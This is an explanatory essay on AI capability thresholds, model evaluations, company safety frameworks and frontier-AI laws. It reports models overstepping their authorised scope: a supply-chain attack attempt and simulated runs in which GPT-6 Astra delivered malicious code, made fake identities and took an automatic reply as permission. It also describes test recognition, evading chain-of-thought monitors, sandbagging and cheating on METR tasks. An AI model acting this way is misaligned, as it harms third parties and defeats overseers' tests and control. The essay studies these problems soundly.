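OpenAI's requirements for Astra now cover unauthorised action by the model as well as misuse by people. OpenAI says it monitors everything the model does and tests its alignment before staff can use it internally. Anthropic has added a filter that blocks an apparent attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. These measures would have had a decent chance of stopping the intrusion, whatever level the model had reached.

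### Asking permission from an automatic reply

AISI had an incident of its own in late July. It had given agents live internet access so they could download tools, but hadn't told them what else they were allowed to do with it, as OpenAI points out. Willison quotes the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried a *supply-chain attack*, which means slipping malicious code into software the target relies on. It set up an account and tried to persuade a real volunteer to accept its code, but failed.

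The institute then built a simulation to see how often models do this. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a hard hacking exercise, every earlier attempt has failed and the internet is available. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so the agent couldn't hurt anyone. The researchers turned off OpenAI's hacking filters and ran each scenario five times.

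GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 was tested in fewer scenarios. In the process, Astra created fake identities and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security warnings.

This measure reflects ability as well as propensity. Many runs ended because the model couldn't get past the simulated checks for opening an account. A less capable model with the same propensity would complete fewer attacks and look better behaved. Some of the gap between Astra and Sol may therefore be due to skill.

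Stating the limits of the model's permission made a large difference. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks, Souly and colleagues added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Runs with a completed attack fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. The four remaining attacks were on targets that the instructions had plainly excluded.

In the same ten scenarios without that sentence, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. No person was there to answer, and the software always replied, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". In 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic. The older models never asked. Asking is better, and a company could make use of it by having a person answer or by making the automatic reply a refusal.

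The main doubt is whether Astra behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. It often reasoned about this and sometimes used it as an excuse. But it also attacked targets it had described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. For example, it dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted only 63 characters. Souly and colleagues think awareness of the simulation may have raised the rate, so 29% is a poor estimate of what Astra would do in ordinary use, especially with its filters on. The result is better evidence that OpenAI's own test, in which Astra never overstepped, missed something.

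### Using the same skills for defence

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, measured what happened when Anthropic gave a group of large American firms Claude Mythos Preview in April for defensive work under Project Glasswing. The comparison group was mainly Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic doesn't allow to use its models.

Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, moved to other companies' code. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere, so some of the benefit may have reached firms without the model.

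Disclosure carries a risk, because attackers read the announcements too. Mosk found no sign that they gained from the extra ones. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, but only because more flaws were disclosed. The number exploited didn't change. If a firm discloses 2,000 flaws instead of 1,000 and attackers exploit 14 either way, the share halves without preventing a single attack. The study does show that defenders fixed many flaws without helping attackers exploit more.

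It also covers a period when the defenders had the better model. Attackers will catch up as open-weight models improve. Mosk also couldn't see whether customers had installed the fixes. The NCSC has advised British organisations to take outdated systems offline and to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. According to TechCentral.ie, Hugging Face said it couldn't use American commercial models to analyse the July attack because the work meant feeding them large volumes of real attack commands, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Vetted access for security teams would help, provided they can get it before an attack is under way.

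Defence probably offsets a good part of the added risk for firms that get strong models early and can fix their software quickly, but much less of it for everyone else. Defence also does little to stop a model from misusing a system that works as designed. The Philadelphia police, for example, had no flaw to patch, because the tip form was meant for anyone to use.

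## Whether a threshold can be measured and kept

A capability threshold is useful only if the developer can tell when a model has reached it and then does what it promised. Tests can mislead in several ways, and by the time the results arrive, the developer usually has a new model it wants to sell.

### Why testers keep writing harder tests

Failing an easy test suggests that a model is safe, but passing it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses almost certainly can't teach a beginner to make a virus. If it answers them all, it may still be useless in a laboratory, since the answers may be in any textbook.

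Testers in biology have needed harder tests several times as models improved. Once models knew the textbook material, testers wrote questions that were hard to answer with a web search. By 2024 models did about as well on these as doctoral students who had an hour per question and could look things up. Critics replied that laboratory work is mostly fixing what goes wrong. The start-up Future House tested that skill in 2024 and found models well below PhD-level researchers, although the researchers could use tools that the models lacked. By 2025 the best models were better than experts at troubleshooting, and the debate turned to whether a beginner could act on the models' advice.

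These objections were reasonable, but a harder test also has a cost. Suppose that 10% of new models would really help a beginner make a weapon. All of them pass an easy test, but so do 60% of the harmless models. The chance that a model which passes is dangerous is then

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 16%

and a model that fails is certainly harmless. Now suppose 90% of the dangerous models pass a harder test and only 10% of the harmless ones do. Half the models that pass are dangerous, which is much better grounds for an expensive decision. But about 1% of those that fail are dangerous too, and the easy test would have caught them. A company could use both tests, with cheap safeguards for any model that passes the easy one and costly safeguards for any that passes the hard one.

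OpenAI replaced two of its older biology tests for the Critical level when it assessed GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. The post leaves open whether the new tests are better because its author, like most outsiders, lacks the biological expertise to judge.

### A test that might justify stopping

It would help to agree in advance on a result that would justify a halt. One proposed test is a randomized trial in which people without expertise try to make a fairly harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and the rest only the internet. Each would get $50,000, perhaps three months, and a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab, and anyone who succeeded would receive a large payment. They would have to find a method, buy equipment, get past suppliers' customer checks and teach themselves the techniques. An expert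 could watch and step in, and a trusted team working with the police could take over the most dangerous steps.

With 50 people in each group, the participants' budgets would total $5 million. Detecting a doubling of the low success rate Hong and colleagues found would take about 320 people per group, which would raise the total to $32 million. Neither figure includes the cost of laboratories, supervisors and prizes. A leading AI company could afford either. Time is the bigger obstacle, because the company would have to hold back a finished model for months or accept a result that applies to an older one.

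Even with this trial, people could disagree about which virus to use, who counts as a non-expert and whether a 5% success rate is high enough to worry about. If both groups often succeeded, the result would be alarming, but restricting the model would hardly help, because people could succeed without it.

### Scores that miss what a model can do

A tester who asks a question once and accepts the reply may badly underestimate a model. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study in which a team of agents did 4.3 times as well as a single agent on a test of security flaws. A company that had tested only the single agent would have seen less than a quarter of the team's performance. Yet only seven of the 12 company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) state an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities.

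Tests of safeguards can also be too easy to pass. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warned in a paper published on 13 November 2026 that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use. A model may refuse a dangerous request at first but grant it after the user rephrases it several times.

Refusals make scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model faces 100 biology questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and refuses the other 30. Its raw score is 60%, but it may know more than that. OpenAI counts such refusals as successes, which gives an upper limit of 90%. If the next model knows as much but refuses 50 questions, it will get about 43 of the remaining 50 right, and its upper limit will rise to 93%. The model has only become more cautious, but the higher figure looks like progress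 in biology. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* attributes the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores to counting refusals as successes.

Cheating can make a score almost meaningless. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release to estimate its time horizon at a 50% success rate. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

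METR considered none of these figures robust, but still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That may well have been right, but METR must have relied on other evidence and its own judgement, because a range of 11 to 270 hours for the time horizon is too wide to show much.

### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers it suspected a test or refused to answer in about 13% of one set of tests, much more often than earlier models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. It generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside the model linked to suspicion of a fake scenario, it mentioned tests less and in some cases misbehaved more.

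The model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explains only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected that noticing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles, which would be a fairly innocent cause. But whatever the cause, if a model behaves well only when it notices a test, evaluators can't rely on the results to predict how it will behave elsewhere.

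OpenAI had the same difficulty a year later. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra had already recognised many tests, sometimes without mentioning it, so counting only the times a model mentions a test underestimates how often it recognises one.

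Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The warning applies to OpenAI's own finding that Astra never went beyond its authorised target.

A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested matters most for tests of propensity, because a model that behaves well under observation may behave differently elsewhere. It matters less for tests of capability, because knowing about the test doesn't give a model the skill to break into a browser. But a model could still sandbag, or deliberately underperform. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on some biology tests, which made Mowshowitz worry about sandbagging. Ordinary variation between models would produce a similar result, so the scores alone aren't enough to identify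 the cause.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. In Souly and colleagues' simulated supply-chain attacks, Astra sometimes used its suspicion that it was in a simulation as an excuse to misbehave. Developers therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming that a model always behaves slightly worse in real use than in tests.

### Eight months on ARC-AGI-3

A good test still needs to give enough warning. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model explores and solves unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve all of the benchmark's environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

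The same model scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The choice of set-up therefore changed the score by about 30 percentage points, which could easily decide whether a model appears to have crossed a threshold. In September, OpenAI had announced 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Using that figure would make the rise look even faster, but it is safer to compare scores from the standard set-up.

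A score of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and 70.3% means odds of about 2.4 to 1. The odds rose at least 230-fold in eight months, or roughly doubled every month. At that pace, a score would go from 10% to 50% in little more than three months. If a company set an alarm at 10%, the score would reach 50% at about the time the proposed virus trial ended, leaving no time to analyse the results.

Real progress is less smooth. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quotes, called GPT-6 Astra "a meaningful step change", and a sudden jump in capability may take a model past both the alarm and the threshold at once. ARC-AGI-3 measures puzzle-solving, so a jump in its scores doesn't show that hacking or biology skills will improve at the same speed. But it does make it unwise to assume that a model scoring near zero on a task will need years to become good at it.

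Developers can allow for this by setting an early-warning level below the real threshold. Google did so, and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview crossed the warning level for hacking in March 2025. Newman and colleagues quote Google as saying that a later version might reach the full threshold within months and that the company had sped up its work on safeguards in anticipation. They recommend wide safety margins, which are sensible, though wider margins will also trigger more warnings for harmless models.

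### Where "nine of twelve" comes from

The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claims in its photo caption that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution and then moved the goalposts as competition increased. It gives no source for the claim.

The figure of nine probably comes from METR, which found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 company policies it examined in December 2025. The nine companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. That count doesn't show that all nine later moved their thresholds.

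The part of the newspaper's sentence about goalposts resembles a finding in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI. Seven experts graded nine companies. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger levels, which reviewers called a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names the same four companies. The newspaper's sentence therefore seems to join two findings.

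Nine companies had thresholds, and at least five of them, including xAI, later weakened some part of their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared successive versions of the xAI and Google DeepMind policies and also noted changes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | A draft set specific capability thresholds | The final policy of August 2025 dropped them, a month after xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking scores exceeded the draft's limits |
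| xAI | Would notify law enforcement immediately | "May notify" |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for faster AI research, with twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example | Faster than "historical rates", with no number |
| Google DeepMind | Two hacking thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| OpenAI | A dedicated effort to find new categories of risk | No comparable commitment |
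| Anthropic | Would pause by itself if safeguards were inadequate | Removed in February 2026, with a long public explanation |

Some of these changes affect the threshold, and others affect what happens when a model reaches it. Anthropic can keep its definition of a dangerous model and still weaken the policy by dropping its promise to stop even if other developers don't. Google DeepMind's revision was stricter in some respects, since it also added manipulation and misalignment to the risks it covers.

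### What the policies commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, who work or worked at the safety nonprofit SaferAI, also scored all 12 policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One or two researchers gave the initial scores, and two others reviewed them all for consistency.

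Anthropic had the highest score (34%) and Cohere the lowest (8%). OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so many of the gaps aren't due to a lack of known methods. On governance, the best commitments would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Companies could adopt many of these governance practices from banks, which have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades.

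These scores measure documents, so a cautious company that publishes little would do badly, and a company could score well for having a threshold even if that threshold was far too high. SaferAI also helped write G42's policy, which came third, although the team published its reasons for every score. The study assessed Anthropic's policy before the February 2026 rewrite, so the policy's 34% score doesn't describe the current version.

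The study is most useful on the wording of promises. Most policies use phrases such as "may consider" when they discuss a pause, and company leaders usually make the final decision. Such vague wording makes it hard to prove that a company broke its promise. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate in terms that an outsider could check.

Several policies also measure risk against competitors. OpenAI isn't alone in letting itself lower its safeguards when a competitor's are weaker, as GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains. A single decision of this kind can be sensible, because a criminal could just use the other model. But suppose each release may be 10% riskier than the riskiest model already available. After eight releases, the permitted risk would be

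1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1

times what it was at the start, although no company had added more than 10%.

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all endorsed some form of slowdown or pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these proposals depend on companies in several countries stopping together under terms that outsiders could verify, and that they leave open what would trigger or end a pause. An agreed pause would do more good than one company stopping alone, but it is also much easier to support because it requires everyone else to agree.

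### How Anthropic judged its own thresholds

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in an amended S-1 filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if Anthropic either observes a doubled pace of progress or expects one. Anthropic based its decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

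Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

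The two accounts agree that the threshold matters now, but for different reasons. METR estimated that a near doubling had already happened, at least for tasks with clear goals. Anthropic may reasonably say that progress on such tasks overstates progress in general. Outsiders can't resolve this or check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up, which is a plausible reason for secrecy.

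Counting a threshold as met once a developer expects to cross it is a good answer to the problem of late tests, because the developer can act before it has proof. It also leaves more to the developer's judgement, and the August report suggests that Anthropic's judgement had been too relaxed.

OpenAI made a similar declaration that month. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model the company had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. He credited OpenAI for admitting this but doubted that its extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

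Anthropic has two thresholds for AI help with chemical or biological weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower one, which covers known kinds of weapon. In November, the company judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one, which covers new kinds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with that decision but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

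The higher threshold has changed. In the 2025 version that METR quotes, a model would cross it by substantially helping a moderately resourced state weapons programme, which could include speeding up existing work. Version 3.4 refers instead to a well-funded team developing new weapons. This makes the threshold easier to reach because the team need not work for a state, but harder because speeding up work on a known weapon would no longer be enough. Showing that Anthropic raised or lowered the threshold would require testing the same model against both definitions.

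### False alarms and raised thresholds

Some critics of this record think companies warn of danger too early, and usually cite GPT-2. Others think companies raise their thresholds as soon as a model reaches them.

An alarm can be justified even if most alarms like it turn out to be false. Suppose each of 100 models has a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, and a delay that costs $100 million would prevent it. Delaying all 100 would cost $10 billion and prevent $20 billion of damage on average, even though about 98 of the delays would achieve nothing. If the disaster cost only $3 billion, the delays would cost more than they saved. Whether the critics' complaint about GPT-2 is right therefore depends on numbers that nobody knew.

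When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring biological weapons and added stronger protections. Hong and colleagues later included Opus 4 among the models in their trial, and the result makes those protections look less necessary, though the trial was too small to settle whether they were needed. Anthropic kept selling the model, so being too cautious cost it much less than a halt would have.

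Repeated alarms also make people stop listening. But GPT-2 is weak evidence that today's thresholds are too low, because OpenAI held the model back years before any company published a threshold.

xAI dropped the specific limits in its draft policy shortly after releasing a model that exceeded them. This is the best evidence that a company abandoned a threshold because its model had reached it. METR still counts xAI among the companies with thresholds because xAI's final policy describes numerical ones that it "may utilize". Google DeepMind merged its hacking thresholds about six months after Gemini passed the early warning. The timing is suspicious, but making a threshold vaguer doesn't necessarily raise it.

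Companies don't always move a threshold when they reach it. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at Critical for hacking and paused work on it, and Anthropic announced that it had met its own research threshold while preparing to sell shares. But companies' promises to stop at a threshold have proved much less durable than their promises to test whether they have reached it. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* relays the argument that this is because investors and suppliers of computing power won't keep funding a company whose commitments reduce their returns.

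### Learning or convenience

Developers reply that tests and thresholds should change as people learn more about how harm happens. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how companies choose which extreme risks to cover and set thresholds meant to keep those risks acceptable. A threshold stands in for a harm, so if the threat model behind it was wrong, the threshold probably was too. All 12 policies METR examined allow for updates.

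The forum has also argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that the model has become less dangerous. A company that loosens a threshold should make clear whether it did so because of competition or because of evidence about the model's danger.

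A company's revision of a threshold is more convincing if the company announces it before testing the model that would benefit. Similarly, a teacher can properly raise the pass mark in September because last year's exam was too easy, but shouldn't change it after seeing a favourite pupil's paper, even if the new mark is better. The company should publish the new evidence about the threat with a log of every change, and report how the new model does against both the old and new thresholds. An evaluator with access to the unredacted results could then check whether the change altered the decision.

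The direction of the changes gives some evidence too. If a company had no idea beforehand which way new evidence would point, it should tighten its thresholds about as often as it loosens them. The chance of loosening six out of six would be

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

This is only a rough check, because a company may have started with deliberately strict thresholds, and one decision can produce several revisions at once. It also needs a full list of changes. In their comparison, Stelling and colleagues looked for weakened commitments, so their examples can't show how often companies strengthened theirs.

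A revised threat model should also include a prediction that could turn out wrong. A company that raises its biology threshold because beginners lack laboratory skill is predicting that beginners will do no better with its new model than with the internet. It could let an outside group run a trial and promise to restore the old threshold if beginners do better with the model.

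## Where laws put the line

A company can change its own thresholds whenever its leaders agree, but laws are slow to change. Legislators need a threshold clear enough that developers can tell in advance whether a model crosses it and courts can check afterwards. European and American lawmakers have set several different thresholds, so a model can face strict rules in one place and none in another.

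Take one school. A pupil has a chatbot write a report on *Frankenstein*, and the teacher has a second product grade it. Both run on the same model, which an invented company trained using 8 × 10²⁵ operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. (10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.)

### The grader and the ghostwriter

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use and has separate rules for the general-purpose models underneath them. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating what pupils have learned, so an AI that grades book reports would generally count as high-risk. The AI's supplier will have to manage known risks, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee the product. The Act's exception for narrow or preparatory tasks would probably cover a tool that only checks a report's length, but not one that proposes a mark.

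In this part of the Act, "high-risk" is a much milder label than OpenAI's "High". It covers harms such as a wrong grade keeping a pupil off a course.

The chatbot that writes the report is generally not high-risk. Its supplier mainly has to make clear that the pupil is dealing with a machine, and mark the text as AI-generated in a way that software can detect. The high-risk list makes more sense as protection against decisions that other people make about someone than as protection for learning. A teacher worried about lost learning may find it backwards that the list includes software that watches for cheating during a test but generally not the chatbot that writes the report. A chatbot's classification can also change with its use. A school that uses an ordinary chatbot for grading could take on a supplier's duties, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose.

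The duties for graders don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as grading and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review gives both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

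The model behind both products falls under those rules. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Act's definition, which covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Stricter duties, including testing, incident reporting and security, apply to models with "systemic risk", chiefly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

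That is hard to establish directly, so the Act presumes it for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Good Science Project's *Regulating "AI" Is Confusing* (2024) quotes the clause. The school's model is well over this threshold. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can rebut the presumption with well-supported arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. A company that wasted most of a training run on a failed method and ended up with a mediocre model might succeed. If the Commission disagrees, the company can ask again after six months. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as test results and the number of users.

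### Ten times higher in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The codified definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). A model that took 7 × 10²⁵ operations in the original run and 4 × 10²⁵ afterwards would exceed the threshold. Covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

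Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

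New York's RAISE Act originally set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments in 2026 brought its definitions close to California's, with the same thresholds for training compute (10²⁶ operations), developer revenue ($500 million), and harm (50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage). The act takes effect in January 2027.

Congress has passed no comparable law. The main bill before it is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It has the same compute threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophe, but its heavier duties depend on spending as well as revenue. A "large" developer would have to publish a safety framework. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "very large" one would also have to hire a licensed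 outside body to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient for the model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

| Law | Training compute | Developer size | The school's model, at 8 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | Over 10²⁵, rebuttable | No test | Presumed to count |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties | Doesn't count |
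| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10²⁶ | Over three years: above $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending (large), or above $5 billion and at least $10 billion (very large) | Doesn't count |

None of the American definitions separates the chatbot from the grader, though other laws, such as those on discrimination, may apply to the grader. The definitions also don't let a developer argue that a model over the line is harmless. Compute and money determine who has duties, and the 50-death figure determines only what those duties are about. The text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't set obligations by what a system can do, although Saxena (2026) describes it that way in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Capability comes in later, when a large developer picks the thresholds for its own framework, and companies' record on thresholds is a reason to be uneasy about leaving that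 choice to them.

### What would let the government stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as present or impending. The Hugging Face intrusion killed nobody and probably did far less than $1 billion in damage, so to suspend the model involved, officials would have had to show that something much worse was about to happen. Revisions that Trahan outlined on 19 November would also let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, which should be easier to prove than an imminent catastrophic risk. The revised text had not appeared in full by late November.

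Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, sets a similar threshold. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of the same 50 casualties or $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge.

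Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) collects the reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate, objects that officials would also have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the bill is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but says a high bar might make sense to someone who didn't trust the executive branch to use the power fairly. Anthropic has some reason for that distrust, since the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The company said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

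About six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing a much stronger measure, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). Above certain capability thresholds, his proposed law would let the authorities halt training or release when adequate safety assurances were missing, even if nobody had identified an imminent danger. If Congress adopted it, developers would have to show that their models were safe enough.

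### Why lawmakers counted operations

A developer can work out a model's training compute before the model exists:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

A company with 10,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would cross the European line after about 29 days and the American one after about 290. The company knows this when it books the chips, and a regulator can check the figure against invoices and electricity bills. Capability tests can't start until there is a model to test, and the model can distort the results, though not the company's bills, by underperforming on purpose.

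Ruan and colleagues found that compute is also a fair guide to ability, but only among models trained the same way. A developer that finds a better training method can build more capable models with the same amount of compute.

Compute thresholds seem to miss some capable models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a December post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). It includes training after the original run, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. The American definitions would therefore count the same operations and still miss these models.

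"Most" allows for exceptions. A reply to backslashN suggests that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could be above the line. If so, the state laws still cover the strongest Claude models but miss the group just behind them.

The gap will probably grow. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a model that once took 10²⁶ operations needs only

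10²⁶ / *g*ᵗ

With *g* at 6, that is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and below the European line after 15 months. Anthropic has recommended since June that lawmakers lower the American line to 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks this could affect the company more than most of its rivals, which makes the proposal more credible. At that pace, lowering the line would still delay the drop below it by only about 15 months.

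McCandlish also says that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That may be right, but the agents were OpenAI's, and he acknowledges that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures.

The FRONTIER Act requires the regulator to review the compute threshold at least every two years and to take account of more efficient algorithms, but it only allows the regulator to raise the threshold. This is a serious flaw, because more efficient algorithms are the best reason to lower it.

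### A better number from inside the training run

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. For each token, the loss is

−log p(the token that actually came next)

averaged over a large sample, so a lower number is better. This has an advantage over compute, because a more efficient method shows up as a lower loss. But the figure depends on the sample of text and on how the software splits it into tokens, which makes companies hard to compare, as Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes.

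Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own losses. The comparison in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* counts fairly strongly against the idea of a single limit. The ability scores come from an index that Anthropic compiles from many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

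A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Most of the difference in capability comes from reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, the stage at which OpenAI's agents learned to cheat. The table is evidence against relying on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed using loss alongside other measurements.

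### Testing the model instead

Laws could instead base the duties on what a model can do, since that is what people fear. Kaplan favours a similar approach, using ability scores taken after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability trigger would cover a capable model trained with too little compute to reach a compute threshold, and exempt a weak model that exceeded it.

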